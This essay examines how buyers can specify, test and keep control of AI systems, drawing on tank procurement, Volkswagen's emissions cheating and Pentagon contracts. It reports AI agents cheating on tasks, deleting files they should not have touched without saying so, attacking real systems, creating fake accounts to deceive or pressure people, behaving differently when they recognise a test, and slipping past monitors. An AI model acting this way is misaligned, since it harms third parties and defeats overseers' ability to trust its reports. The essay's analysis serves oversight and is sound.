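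The developer may also not know how to repair the fault. If an inspector finds that a model sometimes fails to follow its instructions, more training may make this rarer without removing the cause. The buyer may then do best to remove some of the system's permissions or return to an earlier version. To do this without the developer's help, the buyer must control the software around the model and have kept the earlier version.

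## Whether tests can replace a specified safety mechanism

Going back to an earlier version of a model helps only if the buyer knows that version was safer, which the buyer usually learns from tests. A buyer who lets the seller design the safety mechanisms depends on tests even more, because nobody can read those mechanisms in the model's weights. Supporters of competing designs think a good enough acceptance test can show whether the mechanisms work, while supporters of specified mechanisms think it can't, at least for rare and serious failures. People who would require a safety case treat tests as one kind of evidence among several.

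### What makes a test informative

A test result is a good guide to how a product will perform in use if the test conditions resemble that use, failures are common enough for testers to see some, the product does not change after the test, and it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

The Army could not meet all of these conditions even for a tank. The US Army Operational Test and Evaluation Agency's *Test Design Plan, New Army Battle Tank, XM1, Operational Test I* (1976) describes the soldiers' trials of the two prototypes. Crews would fire at silhouettes of the Soviet T-64 tank from 500 to 3,000 metres, while soldiers playing the enemy tried to keep their sights on the moving prototypes. The planners expected too few repetitions of any one activity to give high statistical confidence. They also left out the usual reliability calculations, because the trial lasted only two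 weeks and the maintenance was not typical. So the Army knew in advance that the trial would reveal little about reliability, and most of the XM1's faults appeared only after the award.

The testers remedied this with much longer driving trials in 1978 and 1979, in which the tank failed often enough to give them plenty of data.

| Condition | Tank | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The test resembles use | Mostly: the mud and the shells are real, but the enemy is not | A simulator can come close for a narrow job, but nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model |
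| Failures are common enough to see | Yes for engines and tracks; much harder for armour, because each shot damages the target | Yes for cheating and for attacks that get past safeguards; no for rare catastrophes |
| The product stays the same | Not always: Chrysler changed parts of the early M1 without telling the Army | A fixed copy of the weights does, but the seller may change its filters |
| Testing does not affect behaviour | Yes | Doubtful |

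The third condition is easier to meet for an AI model than for a tank, because every copy of the weights is the same model, while a production tank can differ from the prototype in hundreds of small ways. The buyer still has to repeat its tests when someone changes the instructions, tools or data around the model.

### How many clean runs it takes

If the control-room assistant makes a dangerous recommendation with probability p each time, and the test runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the buyer rules out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The cutoff is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or, in logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the buyer can be 95% confident after n clean runs that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

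| Clean runs | Failure rate the buyer can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | More than 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | More than 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | More than 1 in a billion |

If the assistant fails even once, the buyer needs about 474,000 runs instead of 300,000 to establish the same bound of 1 in 100,000.

Three hundred thousand runs may be feasible for software. A grid simulator that checks one recommendation a second would finish in three and a half days, but a person who spends five minutes judging each answer would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Testers therefore often have another AI model judge the answers, and that model makes mistakes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests. It refined the monitor several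 times and still treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people check each case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but does not find the cases its tool missed.

If the judge misses a share m of all failures, the testers observe failures at a rate of only p(1 − m), and the bound weakens to 3/(n(1 − m)). A judge that misses half of all failures doubles the number of clean runs the buyer needs, to 600,000.

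The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose a model always fails in some situations and never in others. Running 25 situations a thousand times each then gives the buyer 25 useful trials, not 25,000. Attackers also look for the situations where the model fails instead of picking requests at random, so a low average failure rate may be little protection against them.

### Two papers from 1993

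In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli analyzed this problem for software such as aircraft flight controls. Designers of such software may want a failure rate of about one per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to 340 years.

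Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. Engineers can fit a curve to the bugs they find and project how reliable the software will become, but the projection goes far beyond anything they have observed. They can also run several separately written programs and use the majority output. The programs' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the programs fail independently, and experiments had shown that separate teams make related mistakes. Confirming independence at such low rates would take about as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

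Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, and nobody has any other reason to trust it, the chance that it will run equally long again without failing is only about one half. A similar result holds for separate runs. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, the chance that the next m runs are clean after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. Littlewood and Strigini thought that a good development process, a record of similar products and mathematical proof could add some confidence, but not enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

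Testing can still be useful for AI, because a few hundred runs are enough to measure many of the failures that models have now. These papers concern failure rates far lower than anyone can credibly claim for a frontier model. The limit on testing matters more when a model has many users or when a single failure would be a disaster. A model that answers a million requests a day and fails on one in 100,000 still fails ten times a day.

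The same arithmetic applies to specified mechanisms. In the simulated Greek power grid, the approval software enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs, but that record alone rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 470. An engineer can be more confident than that in the approval software because it is ordinary code, which people can check line by line. Nobody can check the model that way, so confidence in it has to depend far more on its test record. This seems to me a better reason to specify mechanisms than general distrust of sellers.

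### The cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in September 2015 that the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In an official test, the car sits on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as in the test. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

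Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. This more realistic test revealed excess emissions that the official one had missed, but it could not show why the results differed. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. The company admitted what the software did only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

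American rules required carmakers to disclose any device that made the pollution controls less effective, and Volkswagen had left this one out of its applications. A disclosure rule can't stop a seller from lying, but it gave regulators a clear violation to punish once they learned about the software, without any argument about whether the official test had been fair.

In *How They Did It*, Contag and colleagues (2017) analyzed the code of about 900 versions of engine-control software and found a potential cheating device in more than 400, covering eight years. They could also identify the exact conditions the software used to detect a test. Road tests of that many versions would have taken far longer and shown only the emissions.

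Disclosure would help less with an AI model, because nobody can yet search the weights for the equivalent of the steering-wheel check. Training records would still be useful, because they could show whether the developer had trained the model on the buyer's test questions or rewarded it for cheating.

Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their test detector on purpose, but an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. An honest developer may therefore not know there is anything to disclose.

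### How well tests separate products

Even an imperfect test can help a buyer choose between products. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing safety results for frontier models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the company has run on 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

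The results varied enormously:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. They also show that a buyer can't rely on the developer's name, since three of these four models come from Google and two of them came out within a week of each other. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and a buyer should probably do the same.

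The test is much weaker as evidence that the best model is safe. The design allows as few as 125 runs, and even if a model never cheated in 125 independent runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Repeats of the same scenario are not really independent, so the rate could be higher still.

A good score on one test may also not carry over to another. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, made more unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises than two earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, for example. These results came in September 2026, two months before Gray Swan's results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in the newer version, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. To find out,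 someone would have to run both tests on both models.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of test. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that he was evaluating its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out using one, and Astra used the program in none of five runs. The model may have misunderstood the first instruction rather than cheated. But five clean runs are weak evidence, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of producing them.

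Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The most resistant model's safeguards failed in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried a thousand times against that model would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A buyer worried about determined attackers should therefore specify both a refusal rate and the number of attempts the system has to withstand.

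Even cheating on a small task may matter to a buyer of safety-critical systems, for the reason Cawley (2026) gives in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An experiment by Anthropic gives this some support. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat, then put it in a simulation based on a real attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. This shows that cheating can spread to more serious behaviour when a developer trains for it heavily, but not that a model with a cheating rate of 8% is ten times as dangerous as one with 0.8%.

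### When a model takes the real world for a test

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic normally puts around its released models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

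The institute's researchers then repeated the exercise in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its human targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in other companies' models.

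Newer Claude models attacked less often in these simulations, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training should carry over to real use, but good behaviour that depends on noticing a test might not, and a buyer could not tell which it was getting from the lower attack rate alone.

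Anthropic's own four incidents, in exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, show the opposite mistake. In the most serious, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly stated that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

Anthropic tested whether the evidence had been that unclear. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were shown each piece of evidence on its own judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the incident from just before the model settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often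 as before.

An explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package by its original route. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. Testers could easily miss this effect if they used only short tasks, because a model might follow an instruction at the start of a job and gradually stop following it over hours of work.

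Recognising a test can therefore bias the result in either direction. A model will look safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects a test. If it behaves recklessly because it thinks nothing is real, the test may exaggerate the danger, unless the model also mistakes real environments for simulations, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic thinks this mistake may come partly from training, since many of its training environments are simulations and the models may learn to assume they are in one.

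The company later measured how often its models took a severely harmful action in a simulated exercise that had no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The drop from 82% is clear, but the two newer models' rates are too close to rank them. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which makes the results hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible for a buyer, because a model can badly misjudge whether its situation is real.

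Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 was this badly behaved. None had combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. The company had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure and respecting limits. It dropped these exercises from the final version partly because employees found the model more usable without them. The final version did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now thinks the decision was a mistake. A buyer who saw only the scores could reasonably have found nothing wrong, but the training records would have shown that the exercises were gone.

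These incidents also count against relying on specified mechanisms without testing them. Isolation from the internet is one of the simplest safety mechanisms, but a misconfiguration had defeated it in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour when researchers ran them on the records. But a separate monitor that reviewed the records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

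### Whether a model knows it is being tested

Before these incidents, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) had measured how well models recognize tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Today's models are far more capable, and I expect them to be better at this too.

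UK AISI met the same difficulty when it tested whether AI coding assistants would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage in any of the models it tested. But both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 could tell tests from real use when asked, which makes the result less reassuring. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes this kind of testing as "still nascent".

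Examining a model's internals might show whether it has recognised a test, even if it doesn't say so. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Recognising tests therefore probably made its results look better, though not by enough to explain all of its good behaviour.

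The results for Mythos 5 are less clear. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions to examine 234 actions in which the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 actions, or 19%, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. Another tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing the surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not express. But Anthropic treated them as weak evidence because the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details and the second tool gives only single-word scores.

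Evidence like this is not enough for a buyer to accept or reject a product. For now, these methods are more useful for deciding what to test next. For instance, if the results suggest that a model represents its surroundings as possibly artificial, testers can make those surroundings more realistic and see whether its behaviour changes.

### What would settle the point

The most direct evidence would come from comparing test scores with how the same versions later performed in real use. A buyer could record its predictions before deployment, log serious failures afterwards and check whether models with better scores failed less. This would require many models and honest reporting, and evidence about rare failures would still accumulate slowly. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and a record of correct predictions would be a good answer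 to that doubt.

Testers could learn something sooner by looking for faults that someone has planted. One team would train models with known hidden faults, and another would test them without knowing which models were faulty. Anthropic did part of this with a model it deliberately trained to cheat, although the people running the test knew what they had made. Even a team that found all 20 planted faults in a small trial could still be missing up to 14% of faults of that kind, and natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

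The buyer should also check whether the model can distinguish its acceptance test from real work. It could mix test cases with records of ordinary use and ask the model which are which. If the model does no better than chance, the buyer has less reason to worry that it behaves differently when tested. If it does better, the buyer could hide some tests among the system's normal tasks after delivery, as long as other software prevents the model's actions from doing harm.

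If tests regularly predicted failures in use and found most of the planted faults, a buyer could reasonably leave more of the safety design to the seller, at least where it could tolerate an occasional failure. If models with excellent scores kept causing serious incidents, the buyer would need to rely more on mechanisms it could inspect. In either case, testing the model could not show that a disaster was extremely rare, because that would take too many trials. A company that can accept no more than one wrongly disconnected hospital in a billion recommendations therefore has to put a mechanism it can analyse between the model and the switch.

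## Whether competition rewards safety, and who controls the system after the award

A mechanism that keeps the control-room assistant away from the hospital's power line costs money to build and may slow the assistant down. A developer has a commercial reason to build a good one if that helps it win the contract, and to maintain it if the buyer could switch to another developer. Supporters of design competitions tend to assume both conditions hold.

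### Effort follows the score

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its first example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, but opponents thought they would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. A footnote mentions a South Carolina teacher who had passed test answers to her classes to improve her performance rating.

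Hart, Shleifer and Vishny model a contractor who cuts costs in ways the contract doesn't cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker may put effort into the wrong tasks even without cutting anything or working less.

One version of their model describes a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and the builder minds only the total effort, not how it is divided. If the contract pays any bonus for punctuality, the builder earns the most by putting all the effort into finishing on time. If careless work is worth nothing to the owner, the best bonus is therefore zero. A builder who enjoys working up to a point will still do that much for a fixed fee, and has no reason to object to dividing the time as the owner asks.

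In a less extreme case, let M be the value to the buyer of an extra unit of measured work, U the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and k the number of units of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the buyer can measure the measured work perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus rate reduces to M − kU. With M = 1, U = 2 and k = 0.5, the rate is zero. If measured work makes unmeasured work easier, k is negative and the best rate is higher than M.

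For AI, k could go either way. A model that follows instructions more reliably is more useful and probably breaks fewer rules. But Anthropic left some exercises in restraint out of Mythos 5's training partly because employees found the model more usable without them.

AI developers also answer to people other than the buyer. Scientific American reported that OpenAI hastily added surveillance limits to its Pentagon deal after signing it, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was under pressure from inside the company. Such pressure can reward safety that isn't measured under any contract, though it works best on problems that employees and the public have heard about.

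### A competition that picks the less safe bidder

A buyer running a competition can't set the bonus to zero, because it has to choose the winner somehow. Suppose the electricity company gives capability 70% of the score, price 20% and measured safety 10%. The safety score starts at 100 and falls by five points for each dangerous recommendation in 1,000 simulated emergencies. With made-up results for two bidders:

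| | Weight | Bidder A | Bidder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 70% | 95 | 85 |
| Price | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Measured safety | 10% | 40 | 95 |
| Total score | | 86.5 | 85.0 |

Bidder A wins even though its assistant made 12 dangerous recommendations and Bidder B's made one. These weights let one point of capability make up for seven points of safety, and whoever chose them may not have noticed that they were setting that trade-off.

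The company could move some weight from capability to safety, and B would win once safety counted for more than about 12.3% of the score. But at 13%, a third bidder that matched A's price and safety record and scored 100 on capability would beat B.

The weights also influence what developers work on before they bid. Suppose a month of engineering can add either one point of capability or five points of measured safety. Under the original weights, the month adds 0.7 points to the weighted score if spent on capability and 0.5 if spent on safety, so a developer that wants to win works on capability. If capability is weighted at 65% and safety at 15%, the month adds 0.65 or 0.75 points, and the developer switches to safety. A month spent on a fault that the simulated emergencies never reveal adds nothing to the score under either set of weights. Raising the weight on measured safety could draw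 engineers away from such faults.

A developer that has seen the test can also train its model on it. Biddle reported that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements allowed the four AI companies to receive military benchmark datasets, which are standard sets of test tasks. Sharing these is sensible while a company is adapting its model, but the Pentagon would need different, private tests to choose between the adapted models.

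### What a pass mark changes

The electricity company could instead reject any assistant that makes more than two dangerous recommendations in the 1,000 emergencies. Bidder A would then fail, however capable its assistant, and B would win. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work supports this kind of rule. They found that constraints can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to assess, though their example was an employer limiting private business on company time.

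A bad product can still pass by luck. An assistant that averages four dangerous recommendations per 1,000 emergencies, twice the limit, has about a 24% chance of passing. If five bidders all offer assistants this bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 74%. So attracting more bidders can make a short safety test less trustworthy. A longer test mostly solves this problem. With 10,000 emergencies and a limit of 20 dangerous recommendations, each of these assistants would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, provided the emergencies are independent.

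A pass mark also gives no credit for being safer than the limit. The company can fix this by awarding points above the mark, but it still cannot reward work on faults the test does not cover.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another approach, which is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. The electricity company could let developers compete hard on the quality of their recommendations, and pay a different firm a fixed fee for the software that monitors the model and limits its permissions. The developer could then not weaken the monitor to gain points for speed. However, the electricity company would have to integrate the two parts itself or pay someone else to do it. The Army avoided that job by making Chrysler responsible for the whole tank.

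Buyers could test whether competition favours safety by keeping every bidder's safety results, including the losers'. Electricity companies buy many similar systems, so a group of them could award points for safety in a randomly chosen half of their purchases and set a pass mark for it in the rest. They could compare the winners' results on a test no bidder had seen and their serious failures in use. If winners under the points system were as safe as the others, the worry that capability crowds out safety would look exaggerated.

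### Whether the buyer wants the model to refuse

A buyer may not want every safety mechanism it could have. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) described a contract document that the publication had obtained by suing the Pentagon. The document, labelled P00003, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded contract with the same label in a separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026.

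OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract contained this wording. OpenAI said the document was apparently an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. The government promised to send the correct one but gave no date. A later version, signed on 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

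The Pentagon very probably asked for a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the language. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed. OpenAI says it never agreed to such a requirement, while the Pentagon's denial covers only currently active contracts.

People also disagree about what the phrase means. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". If she is right, the Pentagon wanted to remove safeguards that might stop an unlawful or disastrous request when no person does.

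On the other reading, refusals are a defect in a military product. The Intercept asked the public version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and it declined. A military that has lawfully decided to carry out such strikes can't use a tool that refuses to help with them. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the judges who upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic had a similar concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

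A fairly good filter can be very annoying when few requests are bad. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a command sends 10,000 requests a day and the model ought to refuse ten of them. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest, it turns down about 100 legitimate requests, or roughly 11 for every correct refusal. The officers using it could ask for fewer refusals without wanting to do anything wrong, but if the contract rewards only fewer refusals, a model that never refuses will score best.

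A better contract would cap the share of legitimate requests that the model may refuse and set a minimum share of prohibited requests that it must stop. It could also let the model refer doubtful requests to a lawyer or senior officer, so that legitimate ones are delayed instead of refused.

The evidence on whether the Pentagon wants safeguards is mixed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would build technical safeguards to make its models behave properly, "which the DoW also wanted". Altman was announcing a controversial deal and had reason to make it sound careful. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" ruled out company restrictions made for moral or technical reasons. By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI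 had agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

These reports are consistent if the Pentagon wants safeguards against a model malfunctioning but not against the Pentagon's own orders. An army has an obvious reason to pay for tank armour, which protects its own soldiers, but a model's refusal to follow an order often protects someone else, such as a citizen under surveillance or a family near a target.

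This weakens the case for letting the government specify safety mechanisms, because an agency with the power to require a filter can also have it removed, and in a classified contract the public might never know. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores but cannot block anything. It would help if the office that decides what a model must refuse were separate from the one that wants the answers. The Navy does something similar by not letting its submarine programme managers waive safety rules.

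The final OpenAI contract would show whether the company agreed to the clause. To find out what kind of model the Pentagon received, someone would have to test it on legitimate and prohibited requests. Critics would have less to worry about if it refused most of the prohibited requests and few of the legitimate ones, but Khlaaf would be right if it refused few of either.

### Drawings, rented access and copies

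After the award, the buyer's influence depends largely on what technical data and control it has. A buyer with a technical data package and configuration control can have another company make or repair the product. A customer that uses a model on the vendor's servers has neither, and one with a copy of the weights is somewhere in between.

| | Drawings and control of the design | Access through the vendor's servers | A copy of the weights |
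|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after acceptance | The buyer approves each one | The vendor can change the model or filters unless the contract forbids it | The model stays the same until the buyer installs another |
| The vendor withdraws | Another manufacturer can take over | The service stops | The copy keeps running if the buyer has the computers and the right to use it |
| Finding a fault | Engineers can often trace it to a part | The buyer can study requests and answers | The buyer can run any test but often cannot trace the cause |
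| Repairing it | The buyer can hire anyone competent | The buyer can change its own software but not the model | The buyer can retrain the model, probably without the original data |

A buyer's test results may no longer apply after the vendor updates the system. If the electricity company's assistant gets through 300,000 simulated emergencies without a dangerous recommendation and the vendor then replaces the model, the company has not tested the model it now uses. It still needs updates, because attackers keep finding new ways past old filters. The contract could require the vendor to give notice and keep the old version available for a few months, so that the company can run both versions on the same recorded requests. The vendor could make urgent security fixes at once, as long as it reports them and the company tests them afterwards.

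Thayer argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to access is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The argument is sound for models that run on a vendor's servers. It fits Claude Gov less well, since Anthropic could not shut down the deployed model and had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The government ordered its own users to stop using it. A plan for losing a supplier should therefore cover political decisions and court rulings as well as disputes with the vendor.

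The vendor usually knows most about why its system failed. Biddle reported that OpenAI's February contract places company engineers with military units, including combat commands, to help them use its systems. These engineers could spot problems quickly, but the Pentagon would be relying on them to report faults in their own company's product. The contract has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain who checks their work, but the government redacted all of it. Biddle found no such section in the documents released so far on the Google and xAI agreements.

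### How much control open weights give back

A buyer can keep an open-weight model indefinitely and pay any competent company to run it. Will reported that Nvidia's letter to GSA argued that open models help users avoid being tied to one provider and losing "the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, signed the letter, so the argument doesn't come only from businesses that would gain from open ones.

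Open weights restore much less of the control that comes from understanding a design. The buyer may not know what data the developer trained the model on or which faults the developer had already found. The buyer can retrain the model to remove an unwanted behavior, but this may introduce another, so it has to repeat its tests. It can also train the model to stop refusing requests. The risk that a military customer will remove safeguards is greater with open weights, because no vendor is in a position to object. Government checks may also be less thorough, since White House officials said in August that they would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change.

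A buyer that prefers a closed model could ask for a copy to run on its own computers. The developer could instead leave a copy with an independent custodian, who would release it if the developer went bankrupt or withdrew the service. The copy is useful only if the buyer has enough computing power and people who know how to run it, and the only good way to check this is to run it before an emergency. Each extra copy also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. Because the copy does not improve, it mainly gives the buyer time to find a replacement.

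### What it took to replace Claude

Every position in this debate relies to some extent on switching suppliers as a remedy. The Pentagon tried this in 2026, though officials expected it to be difficult. In February, one official conceded to Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) said it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

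Much of the difficulty came from what users had built around the model. Defense One's *Pentagon’s war on Anthropic based on ‘dubious’ legal thinking and ideology* (2026) quotes a defence official who said the military had spent hundreds of hours training Claude. The official said a model that a command had worked with for longer would outperform a rival's, but expected no effect on operations because the command had other AI tools. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, used instructions and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others were deliberately slow to give up Claude.

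New suppliers also need official approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) records that Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before receiving its top-secret facility clearance. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells software security to the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to another model.

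The move went faster than Saunders's estimate suggested. On 10 September, about six months after the formal designation, Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work and that Maven had switched months earlier. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in calling the switch a success. But even if the true figure was somewhat lower, most of the work moved in less time than Saunders had allowed for certification alone. His estimate may have assumed an entirely new system, or the Pentagon may have shortened its checks, which would leave it with less assurance about the new models.

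It is harder to tell whether the replacements are as good. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right when they spoke, since the models had changed by September. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison mostly reflects the government systems, because the official complained that GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to an inbox.

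Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the Pentagon thought of Anthropic. Keeping several models available makes a threat to leave more believable, which gives vendors a reason to fix faults after the award. But the buyer has to test each model separately, and it may become more dependent on the platform that connects them. Maven made it possible to replace Claude in one place for many users. But Palantir owns Maven, and Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data systems. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to run this kind of platform, especially the systems that hold its data. Their advice fits the Claude case because a buyer that owns its data, instructions and workflows has less to rebuild when it changes models.

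Buyers can test how much control they have. The electricity company could run its control room on a second model for a week each year, without the first vendor's help, and record how long the change took, what it cost and whether dangerous recommendations became more common. It could also have someone plant a fault in a test copy and see whether its own engineers can find and repair it. If the company can switch within days and its engineers usually find the fault, renting a model is much less risky than it looks. The Pentagon has already switched, and could give Congress the same figures for each system it moved off Claude, along with the error rates on identical tasks before and after the switch.
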